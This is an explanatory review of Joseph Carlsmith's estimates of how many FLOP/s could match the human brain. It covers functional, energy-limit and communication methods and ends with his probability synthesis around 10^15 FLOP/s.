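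The design of the networks also supports him. Every 10 milliseconds, the first layer of the salamander network processes the last 40 time points again, repeating most of the computation it has just done. The first deep network that imitated a single cortical neuron had the same inefficiency, and a later design with a memory imitated the neuron with far fewer parameters. A memory would help less here, since the other layers would still need their 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, but the total might fall as much as fivefold. Batty's network already has a memory, and its estimate is higher mainly because it runs 12 times as often and because Carlsmith assigns all of its computation to one cell.

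Counting synapses in the retina gives another check. Sarpeshkar allowed one multiplication for each of its billion or so synapses about 12 times a second, and got at least 10^10 FLOP/s. Even one operation per synapse every millisecond comes to 10^12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lower network estimate. This check is partly circular, because it depends on retinal synapses being simple to model. But Baccus, who helped build one of the networks, also thinks simple units are enough. Open Philanthropy notes that he expects "a fairly small network" could reproduce what the retina does, and that adding some of the retina's mechanisms would probably make his models simpler.

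A network can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the retina's. Virgili and Marre describe a deep network that correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond when one flash is missing from a regular series. The researchers who analysed the network suggested that the response comes from several types of cell feeding into one ganglion cell. Later work found that the key component was a different cell, whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. The size of such a network is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the retina is.

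More recent retina models don't change this estimate much. Virgili and Marre say that predicting responses to natural movies seems to take at least three layers, which the salamander network already has. Extra layers needn't add much computation, since that network's second layer accounts for only about 5 per cent of its total. Deep networks are still the most successful models, though other types do as well in some cases. But deep networks can fail on stimuli unlike their training data, so a network that works in all conditions may have to be larger.

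Carlsmith was therefore right to give the high range some weight, but not much. In his appendix on Coefficient Giving's website, he lists the large amount of computing needed to run networks that model neurons among his main reasons for taking figures between 10^17 and 10^21 seriously.

### An image classifier as a piece of visual cortex

Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex, using networks built to recognise objects rather than to imitate neurons. Amodei suggested some of the arguments.

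These networks resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Units in their early layers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons do in V1, the area of the cortex that handles early visual processing. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues predicted the activity of monkey V1 neurons using a network trained to classify images. It accounted for 51.6 per cent of the variation that a model could explain. A network trained directly on the neural recordings did slightly worse, at 49.8 per cent. Other researchers have used such networks to design images that make neurons in a later visual area fire faster than they naturally would.

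EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort an image into one of 1,000 categories. The correct category is among its top five guesses about 95 per cent of the time, and one person who took the test scored 94.9 per cent. People can recognise about ten images a second, so EfficientNet-B2 would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

Two more numbers turn this into an estimate for the whole brain. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes to this kind of classification. The other is how much more computation a network would need to classify images as well as people really do. The estimate is then:

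10^10 FLOP/s × increase needed to reach human level ÷ share of the brain

To estimate the share of the brain that classifies images, Carlsmith starts from rough neuron counts. He puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and V1 alone at 0.3 to 3 per cent. He then assumes that only a small part of this capacity goes to this task.

| Estimate | Capacity used for classification | Share of the whole brain | Increase to reach human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
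|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The tenfold increase roughly covers the difference between the network's 150,000 input values and the million ganglion cells that send signals to the brain. The hundredfold increase is about enough to run BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he basically pulled the last factor of ten "out of thin air".

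The results cover almost the same range as the mechanistic method, but they don't do much to confirm it, because Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". To get well above 10^17 FLOP/s, he says, someone would have to believe that a model of just 1 per cent of V1 needs about 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. He takes this as a weak sign that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

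Using a different network could change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in an image, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as the classifier. Substituting it in the middle estimate, with everything else unchanged, gives 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But it also does more of what the visual cortex does, so it should probably count as a larger share of the brain, which would lower the estimate.

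### What else the visual cortex does

The estimate of what share of the brain classifies images is the weakest part of the calculation, because the visual cortex has no separate compartment for that task. In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) represent both what the animal sees and how it is moving. V1 can also respond differently to identical images depending on where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In people, V1 fills in the missing steps of an interrupted movement, which a simple classifier doesn't do. Neurons in the visual cortex also keep learning, while a classifier's connections normally stay fixed after training.

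Of the 307 V1 neurons in Cadena's recordings, only about half had more than 15 per cent of their variation explained by the image the monkey was looking at. In those neurons, the image explained about 28 per cent on average. Networks could predict about half of that variation, so Carlsmith calculates that the networks account for around 7 per cent of V1's activity (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5).

Using 7 per cent of V1 instead of 1 per cent would lower Carlsmith's high estimate to between 5 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^16. But a model that predicts 7 per cent of the activity in V1 doesn't necessarily do 7 per cent of its work. Kording pointed out to him that a trivial fact about a computer can explain half the variation in what its transistors do.

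Carlsmith's biggest worry is that the question may not have an answer. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, where it isn't clear that any number makes sense, even as a lower bound like a millionth. This is a serious objection to the visual cortex estimate. It applies much less to the retina, where researchers can at least compare a model's output with the signals that travel down the optic nerve.

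### What counts as human level

It's also hard to say how well people classify images. The standard test has 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds that most people couldn't name. But people can tell apart far more than 1,000 things, including about 5,000 faces on average and particular objects such as their own mug. There is also no sharp line between classifying an image and understanding it, since seeing "a child in danger" takes more than recognising a child.

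Networks also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Tiny changes to an image can make a network confuse a school bus with an ostrich, and it is unclear how vulnerable people are to similar tricks. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable than the standard test, the performance of several networks fell by 40 to 45 per cent. BiT-L later got the right answer among its top five guesses 80 per cent of the time. This shows that more computation can help, but it doesn't show how much a network would need to match people.

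Networks sometimes do better than people. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people images for only a fifth of a second, the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures was more than 5 percentage points higher, but people generally did better on altered ones. Carlsmith thinks the human advantages are more impressive overall.

Vision is still a better test than most other tasks, because the brain evolved to recognise food and predators well. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer can do it with one FLOP. Scaling up from that would make the brain look absurdly weak, because it didn't evolve to multiply large numbers.

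### Speech, translation and hearing

Others have applied the same method to hearing and language. Eric Drexler estimated in 2019 that a speech recognition system called Deep Speech 2 does the work of more than 0.1 per cent of the brain on 10^9 FLOP/s, which scales up to at most about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also estimated that Google's translation system does the work of 1 per cent on 10^11 FLOP/s, which gives 10^13. Kurzweil had earlier used a program that locates sounds, which he estimated does the work of 0.1 per cent of the brain on 10^11 calculations a second, or 10^14 for the whole brain.

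Carlsmith didn't check these figures, and they have the same weakness as his own, because nobody knows how to measure what share of the brain a task uses. If translating a sentence uses 0.1 per cent of the brain instead of 1 per cent, the estimate rises tenfold. Language models make the share even harder to assign, because the same network translates, writes code and answers questions.

The method still has an advantage for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. On Coefficient Giving's website, Carlsmith says that the most relevant number is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match people will use, and that functional estimates are especially relevant to it. These estimates start from what engineers have already built rather than from what evolution produced. The first systems to match people may well be inefficient, and could then need far more computing power than the minimum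 required for the brain's tasks.

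## The ceiling set by energy and the estimate from communication

Carlsmith's third approach, the limit method, sets an upper bound on the brain's computing power, whatever its neurons are doing. Some physical limits are far too high to help. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre laptop could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The energy needed to erase information gives a much lower limit, because the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

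### What it costs to erase a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum is now known as Landauer's limit.

A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the cell and its surroundings together can't lose possible states, so the surroundings have to gain what the cell lost, which they do by absorbing heat. The temperature determines how much heat they have to absorb, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020).

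The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the sum is:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules) = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Cold air outside the head makes no difference, because the brain has to get rid of its heat through the blood and skull. The 20-watt figure is at the top of the usual range of 10 to 20 watts. By loose estimates, about 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes on upkeep rather than signalling. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 watts available for electrical spiking in the cortex, and gets 1.2 × 10^21 bits per second.

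Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, had already done this calculation and got a limit more than twice as high as Carlsmith's. He divided 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which gives about 1.6 × 10^22 erasures a second. His energy per bit is too small. The formula gives that value with the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 0.30, instead of the natural logarithm, so he probably used the wrong one.

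Landauer's original formula covers a simple case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, but the brain constantly takes in new information and does many things at once. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute said that doing the calculation rigorously would be a large research project, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He still accepted Carlsmith's calculation as a rough upper bound on the number of bits the brain erases.

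### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A FLOP on an ordinary computer turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits unless the computer saves an input. With 8-bit numbers, erasing 8 bits per FLOP limits a 20-watt computer at body temperature to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. By a 2011 estimate, the most efficient current design for digital multiplication erases 8n^2 bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, which is 512 bits when n is 8.

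Carlsmith also works out a limit from ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. One molecule releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use roughly 10^20 of them a second.

| Minimum used by each FLOP | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erased bits | 10^21 |
| One molecule of ATP | 10^20 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

These limits apply to the brain only if its operations resemble FLOP, which they may not. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it's steel, the amount of mortar doesn't show how many bricks would be enough, because steel might replace many bricks while using hardly any mortar.

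The limit method also needs the premise that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP needed to replace its work. Carlsmith divides this premise into the claims that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

The premise doesn't hold for all computation. David Wallace, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, gave the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. This needn't erase any information, because each such number has only one pair of prime factors, but it can take a huge number of FLOP.

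### Computing without erasing

In theory, a computer can do any calculation in steps that lose no information, which is called reversible computing. For example, a computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, can't recover the inputs, but if it also keeps the 58, it can work out the 23.

The saved numbers pile up, but the computer can copy out the final answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing any bits. Open Philanthropy notes that one such method, which Charles Bennett published in 1989, makes a calculation at worst about two to three times slower. Christiano therefore doesn't think the energy required to erase bits can, by itself, put an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

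Wolpert thinks reversible computing saves no energy, because reusing the computer requires erasing the original input and everything stored along the way. Riedel replies that for most interesting calculations, the inputs and outputs are tiny compared with the intermediate memory. They disagree about that intermediate memory, which running the calculation backwards is supposed to clear without using energy.

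Erasing its inputs alone would bring the brain nowhere near its energy limit. Sarpeshkar estimates that a retina takes in 36 billion bits a second, so erasing everything that reaches both eyes would use only about a hundred-billionth of the 7 × 10^21 erasures a second that the brain's energy supply allows.

Even if reversible computing is possible, the brain may not do it. Riedel pointed out that the software people write erases many bits. He added that when a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly all the information. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected about one erased bit per operation, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). His intuition was that computers don't usually do many complicated things with a bit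 before erasing it.

Christiano doesn't accept that erasing bits is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found useful reversible parts, brains might have relied on them from the start. As an example, he imagines proteins that multiply large matrices directly. Landauer's principle would require these multiplications to be reversible, but reversible multiplications are just as useful for deep learning. Kaplan didn't find this a helpful example of what the brain could be doing.

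A calculation in Sandberg's paper also raises a problem for the premise. He cites a 2010 study of a simple network model in which each neuron lost roughly one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits a second. Those spikes would arrive at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so even at one FLOP per arrival, modelling the network would take 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP for every bit lost. Sandberg treats 10^11 bits a second as a very weak lower bound, and real neurons could erase far more, but the calculation shows that a network can do a lot of arithmetic without losing much information.

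Carlsmith doesn't find the arguments about erasure decisive, which seems right. They show what is usual in human software, and that is weak evidence about cells.

### How much energy the brain's parts use

The stronger argument is that if every useful operation in the brain uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, the brain can perform at most 7 × 10^21 of them a second on 20 watts, whether or not they erase information.

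The brain's known signals use far more energy than that. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT, and Wolpert notes that it sends a single bit along an axon. Sandberg cites an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that passing a signal across one synapse uses about 10^-14 joules, enough to erase about three million bits. The limit would therefore allow three million FLOP for modeling each arriving spike, while Carlsmith's range is only 1 to 100.

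Kaplan thought that large, warm things like neurons were unlikely to compute reversibly. Their signals must be strong enough to stand out from noise, which creates waste heat. They also rely on diffusion, which increases entropy. Engineers also have difficulty limiting waste heat, and a V100 uses about a billion times kT ln 2 for each FLOP.

Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, was less willing to rule it out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he suggested that some chemical reactions inside cells might do something useful using less than kT of energy per operation. He knew of no good evidence either way, but expected any such effects to make only a small difference to the computation needed. He saw no sign of anything in biology like what engineers in his field do, and he was reluctant to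 estimate the computing power needed to match the brain.

Biology sometimes gets close to the limit. Wolpert co-authored a study that found ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, use only about a hundred times the minimum energy. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, though he says he doesn't know.

Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. Open Philanthropy reports that he was very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s would be enough, if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's ATP use is right. Riedel thought it very reasonable to infer a limit of 10^22 FLOP/s, the rounded figure Carlsmith gave him, as long as a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much extra work. He would find it fairly shocking if it couldn't.

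That condition matters because the premise also requires one FLOP to be enough for each operation. Wolpert, like Cao, warned that the brain's chemistry might directly do things that are hard to simulate in silicon. Ordinary signalling uses enough energy to leave a wide margin for this. The margin is smaller for chemical processes that use very little energy, which are also the ones researchers know least about.

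Carlsmith concludes that more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely to be necessary, and he thinks 10^21 is probably more than enough too. He relies partly on the experts' confidence and partly on the lower numbers that most of his other methods produce. But he acknowledges on Coefficient Giving's website that Landauer's principle contributes little to the argument. If the argument depends on the brain's parts being wasteful, there is no particular reason to set the limit at kT ln 2.

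Kaplan found the limit so loose that he compared it to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. He still thought it useful against people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. The limit counts against the idea that matching the brain requires simulating every neuron in full biophysical detail, which Carlsmith very loosely put at 10^24 FLOP/s. But Kording's estimate of 10^20 is well below the limit, as is the estimate of 2 × 10^21 based on the first deep network to imitate a single neuron.

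### The dispute over how efficient the brain is

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is close to the physical limits. He concluded that its energy use is probably within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a computer of its size.

He cared about this because it affects how much AI might improve after machines match the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving for a long time afterwards, and AI might become far more capable very quickly. There is much less room for this if the brain is already near the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had said the brain was about a million times less efficient than the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, quotes him as calling Yudkowsky "completely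 out of his depth".

Cannell first argues that kT ln 2 is too low for any practical computer, because a bit stored with so little energy is as likely to be wrong as right. A reliable bit takes about 10^-19 joules, which is about 50 times kT ln 2 at body temperature. He then estimates the minimum energy for the brain's wiring and for its synapses.

For the wiring, he assumes that a signal must spend the energy of one reliable bit for every nanometre it travels. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres of axons and dendrites, each carrying around 10 bits a second:

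10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

For the synapses, he assumes that each arriving spike is equivalent to an 8-bit multiplication. An analog device has to represent the numbers as amounts of charge, and he calculates that it needs around 100,000 charged particles to get 8 bits of precision despite the noise. That takes about 10^-15 joules per multiplication, or 0.1 to 1 watt for 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts in total, so on these figures its energy use can't be very far from the minimum.

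Critics objected most strongly to the wiring estimate. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and there is no thermodynamic minimum for moving one. The energy that real wires lose depends on their material and voltage, which engineers can change. Cannell's figure matches many existing wires, but this may only show that engineers have settled on similar designs.

They also objected to representing an 8-bit number with 100,000 particles when a digital memory can store it in eight bits. Cannell's partial answer is that a digital multiplier of that precision needs about 10,000 transistors and a lot of wiring. But that again is a comparison with a particular kind of machine. In the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he said he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build.

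With that qualification, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Cannell compares the brain with the best conventional machine that does the same operations in the same space, while his critics compare it with what physics allows. The brain is very far from the physical limit. At 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, each of its 2 × 10^14 synapses would have to erase about four megabytes a second, and nobody has suggested what a synapse could do with so much data.

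In Sandberg's paper, how close the brain is to the limit depends heavily on what counts as an operation. If each synapse needs a Hodgkin-Huxley model, he finds the brain within a factor of about 17 of the limit, but if each spike loses one bit, it is 11 orders of magnitude away. He remarks that assuming a number of operations and then working out how much energy they use "will give you any answer you want".

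*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's energy use at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit. It assumes 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second, each erasing 128 bits, which would require at least 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. With Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second and 8 bits each, the minimum would be about 0.00002 watts, and the brain would use more than 100,000 times that.

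Cannell's synapse figure would greatly lower Carlsmith's ceiling if it applied to everything the brain does. At 10^-15 joules per operation, 20 watts allows only 2 × 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range from the mechanistic method. But by Cannell's own formula, the energy falls fourfold for each bit of precision removed. At 5 bits, about what Bartol and colleagues measured in synapses, the ceiling would be around 10^18. Both numbers assume that the brain computes mainly in the way Cannell describes.

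According to a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, much of Cannell's analysis is a version of the mechanistic method, but Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain, not how much computation the brain itself performs or how efficiently.

The physics may not matter much for AI forecasts. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* called it puzzling that so few people had discussed Cannell's post, given how important its claims seemed. One reply was that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still be cheap to run. It would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

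### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Carlsmith's last approach, the communication method, starts from how much information the brain moves between its parts, which may be easier to measure than how much the brain computes. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and researchers can estimate how much information a spike contains without knowing what the brain does with it.

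AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. This unit comes from a test for supercomputers that uses a large graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. The computer starts at one point, visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The test involves very little arithmetic, so a high score depends mostly on moving data quickly.

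*Brain performance in TEPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) treats neurons as points and synapses as the edges between them, and counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as traversing one edge. It multiplies the number of synapses, which it puts at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the fastest supercomputer on the TEPS test in 2014, scored 0.23 × 10^14, near the bottom of that range.

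To get from TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers with known scores for both. On average they had 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 590 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio:

0.18 × 10^14 × 590 = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s

6.4 × 10^14 × 590 = 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith gives the range as 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, which is closer to what the median ratio of 1.9 produces.

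Once converted to FLOP/s, AI Impacts' TEPS estimate isn't very independent of Carlsmith's mechanistic method, although AI Impacts presents it as a fairly independent complement to estimates based on computation. Both methods start by counting spikes through synapses. The mechanistic method then assigns 1 to 100 FLOP to each spike through a synapse, based on what a synapse might do, while the communication method assigns about 590, based on how engineers build supercomputers.

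A supercomputer's ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS is a poor guide to the brain. The two scores come from separate tests, and most of the machine's arithmetic units are nearly idle while it follows the edges of a graph. The ratio therefore reflects how much arithmetic capacity engineers chose to install, not how much arithmetic each message requires. Those choices also change. Christiano points out that older processors did less computation per unit of communication than the graphics chips now used for AI, so using the older ratio would give a much lower figure for the brain.

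The test also uses graphs unlike the brain. Each point has 32 connections on average, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. The graphs' connections are also random, and if the brain's are more local, its messages should be easier to deliver. AI Impacts expected these differences to be small, but hadn't compared the two kinds of graph in depth.

### Christiano's comparison with a graphics chip

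Christiano's version compares the brain with a single V100 GPU. He assumes that a neuron fires about once a second and that spike timing matters to the millisecond. Each spike then occurs at one of 1,000 possible moments, so it conveys about 10 bits. Assuming microsecond precision instead would only double that figure.

He estimates from the number and length of the brain's fibres that it moves about 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 can move 3 × 10^11 bytes a second to and from other chips, which is 300 times his long-distance estimate, and 10^12 to and from its own memory, which is 10 times his estimate for nearby neurons.

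Christiano argues that if two computers are comparable in one respect and nothing else is known about them, the best guess is that they're comparable in other respects too. In Carlsmith's analogy, if Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's, his fillings probably are too. By this reasoning, the brain's computing power is probably no greater than a V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

An economic argument also supports this. Evolution had to divide energy and space between communication and computation, and each is worth less without the other. Christiano thinks an even split is reasonable in a wide range of cases. Giving half the resources to communication should yield at least half of the most it could provide, and halving that share would allow only 50 per cent more computation. A brain that did 10^20 FLOP/s with so little communication would look badly designed, because it could have gained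 by moving resources from computation to communication.

Biology might have a way of computing that takes very few resources, in which case the brain could do far more computation than the communication estimate suggests. Christiano answers that a machine with better communication might still match the brain's performance with fewer FLOP/s.

The bigger problem is that the result depends on which features someone chooses to compare. Carlsmith also compares memory and power use, counting each synapse as about one byte of memory. The last column of the table shows the computing power each feature would imply for the brain, which is the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s multiplied by the ratio of the brain's value to the V100's.

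| Feature | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The estimates differ by up to a factor of ten million. Including memory raises the estimate because matching the brain's storage would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips. The argument includes no reason for giving communication more weight than memory, and a fair version would have to weigh all such factors.

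Carlsmith puts little weight on the communication method, mainly because he hadn't investigated it or checked Christiano's figures. He also writes on Coefficient Giving's website that the best balance between communication and computation varies by task, and that evolution and engineers face different constraints. He thinks the approach deserves more work, starting with better measurements of how much information the brain moves over different distances.

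Those measurements would be useful even without a reliable way to convert them into FLOP/s. A computer that simulates the brain neuron by neuron has to deliver each spike to every synapse it reaches, so AI Impacts' TEPS figure is also a rough minimum for the communication such a computer would need.

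## How four methods became a figure near 10^15

Carlsmith lists the four methods' estimates and says how much he trusts each one. He then combines them without a formula, giving an overall opinion that he calls a "subjective synthesis" of the evidence.

| Method | FLOP/s for the brain | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, main range | 10^13 to 10^17 | The most | Simple models of neurons and synapses seem adequate to him and to several experts |
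| Mechanistic, more detailed models | Above 10^17 | Little | He sees little strong evidence that so much detail is necessary |
| Mechanistic, models that merge neurons | Below 10^13 | Some | Neurons are noisy and redundant, but he didn't study these models closely |
| Retina, Moravec's figures | 10^12 to 10^15 | Little | They leave out much of what the retina does |
| Retina, deep networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | Little | The networks may be wasteful, and it's unclear how to scale them up |
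| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Little | The inputs are mostly guesses, but they weakly suggest that the main range isn't far too low |
| Limit | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | A probable ceiling | The brain's parts seem to use far more energy than the physical minimum |
| Communication | Up to 10^14, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Very little | He hadn't checked the figures |

The estimate therefore comes mostly from the main mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^15. Carlsmith also uses 10^15 to separate simple models from more complicated ones. Models below it use about one FLOP per arriving spike and neurons no more demanding than Izhikevich's, while figures above it leave room for more elaborate learning, synaptic conductances and dendrites. Choosing 10^15 roughly means assuming that the simple models are enough, or that lower compute needs elsewhere make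 up for whatever they lack.

He has some reason to expect that a computer could match the brain with less computation than the brain itself uses. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on little energy, and grow from a genome far too small to specify every synapse. It had to be made of slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could never start again from scratch. Engineers don't face most of these limits, so many of the brain's tasks may be fairly easy for a computer, even if the brain has to do them in a complicated way.

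### The probabilities

Carlsmith reaches three conclusions:

- With the right software, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could more likely than not match the brain's performance.
- The chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required is under 10 per cent.
- For one specific type of brain model, his median estimate of the FLOP/s required is around 10^15.

The claim that 10^15 is probably enough is different from the median for the brain model, although both contain the same number. The brain model has to meet extra conditions, which are listed in an appendix. It must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, and these must play roughly the same role as the originals. The units can have internal structure, and the model can contain other parts too. But it can't replace a group of neurons with a summary, or rely on an extra, very efficient component to do all the real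 work.

He gives these probabilities for the smallest number of FLOP/s that could run such a model:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What could put the answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | About 15% | Neurons fire less often than he assumes, or a spike takes less than one FLOP to process |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | About 30% | Simple models work, and learning and dendrites add little |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | About 30% | Learning, synapses or firing decisions need more detail |
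| 10^17 to 10^21 | About 20% | Synapses need updating at every time-step, or neurons are as hard to imitate as some deep networks suggest |
| Above 10^21 | About 5% | The energy argument fails, or the brain's chemistry is very hard to reproduce digitally |

Adding these up gives a 45 per cent chance that the model needs at most 10^15 FLOP/s, and a 75 per cent chance that it needs at most 10^17. If the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 2 × 10^15, which fits his "around 10^15". On the same assumption, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model needs more than 10^20.

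Carlsmith suspects that many experts would consider anything below 10^13 too low, but he gives that range a 15 per cent probability, partly because he wants wide error bars. He gives 20 per cent to the range between 10^17 and 10^21, partly because it covers four orders of magnitude and partly to allow for mistakes he hasn't thought of. He doesn't consider these probabilities very robust, and they were still changing somewhat in the final stages of the project.

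These probabilities also don't quite support his main claim on their own. If 10^15 FLOP/s can run the brain model, it can do the brain's tasks, so the chance that it's enough for those tasks must be at least 45 per cent. To get above 50 per cent, as his main claim requires, he has to add the chance that 10^15 is too little for the brain model but enough for some less brain-like program. He thinks it very plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is overkill, but he calls the question of how efficient the best possible program could be "a can of worms" and doesn't try to answer it.

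The shortfall is only five points, and all the numbers are rough, so the main claim still seems reasonable, though he never says how much more likely than not it is. His claim about 10^21 has a wider margin. Allowing less brain-like programs could only reduce the computation needed, so if the brain model has a 5 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21, the chance that every possible program needs more is at most 5 per cent.

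### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

People often summarise all this by saying that the brain "does 10^15 FLOP/s". Carlsmith rejects this kind of statement because it could mean several different things. He groups the possible meanings into four categories: those with no extra constraint, those that involve similarity to the brain, those that involve what people could find, and those that involve some other analogy with computers.

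Christiano suggested testing any such definition by applying it to a computer whose capacity is already known. A good definition should give 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100 chip, because that is what the chip can perform.

With no extra constraint, the brain's equivalent is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program could do the same tasks. This definition fits the review's question most closely, but finding the number requires knowing the best program anyone could ever write. A definition based only on the tasks a machine currently performs can also fail the V100 test, because a better program might do a badly programmed V100's work with far fewer FLOP/s. The number is also little help in predicting when people will get computers to do these tasks because, as Carlsmith points out, it reflects what superintelligent aliens could do with our computers.

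Another option is to require the program to resemble the brain, but it's hard to say how closely. A program could divide its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, but do everything within each hemisphere as efficiently as possible. It might not resemble the brain in any other way.

Asking for "the brain's algorithm" doesn't help, because a computing system can be described at many levels. Carlsmith gives the example of the game *Donkey Kong* running on a 6502 processor. A program could copy the chip's transistors, copy its logic gates, or keep only the overall design and do the arithmetic in its own way. Each version would need a different number of FLOP/s, and none is the single correct account of how the chip plays the game. Copying every transistor would also fail the V100 test badly, because it would take far more than 10^14 FLOP/s. The median near 10^15 belongs in this category,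 and Carlsmith admits that his own condition is somewhat arbitrary and vague.

A definition can instead depend on what could be found by a search like evolution, a particular kind of machine learning, or ordinary human engineering. Carlsmith prefers a definition based on the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match people will use. Estimating that number requires knowing what different kinds of training can produce, and neuroscience provides little evidence about that.

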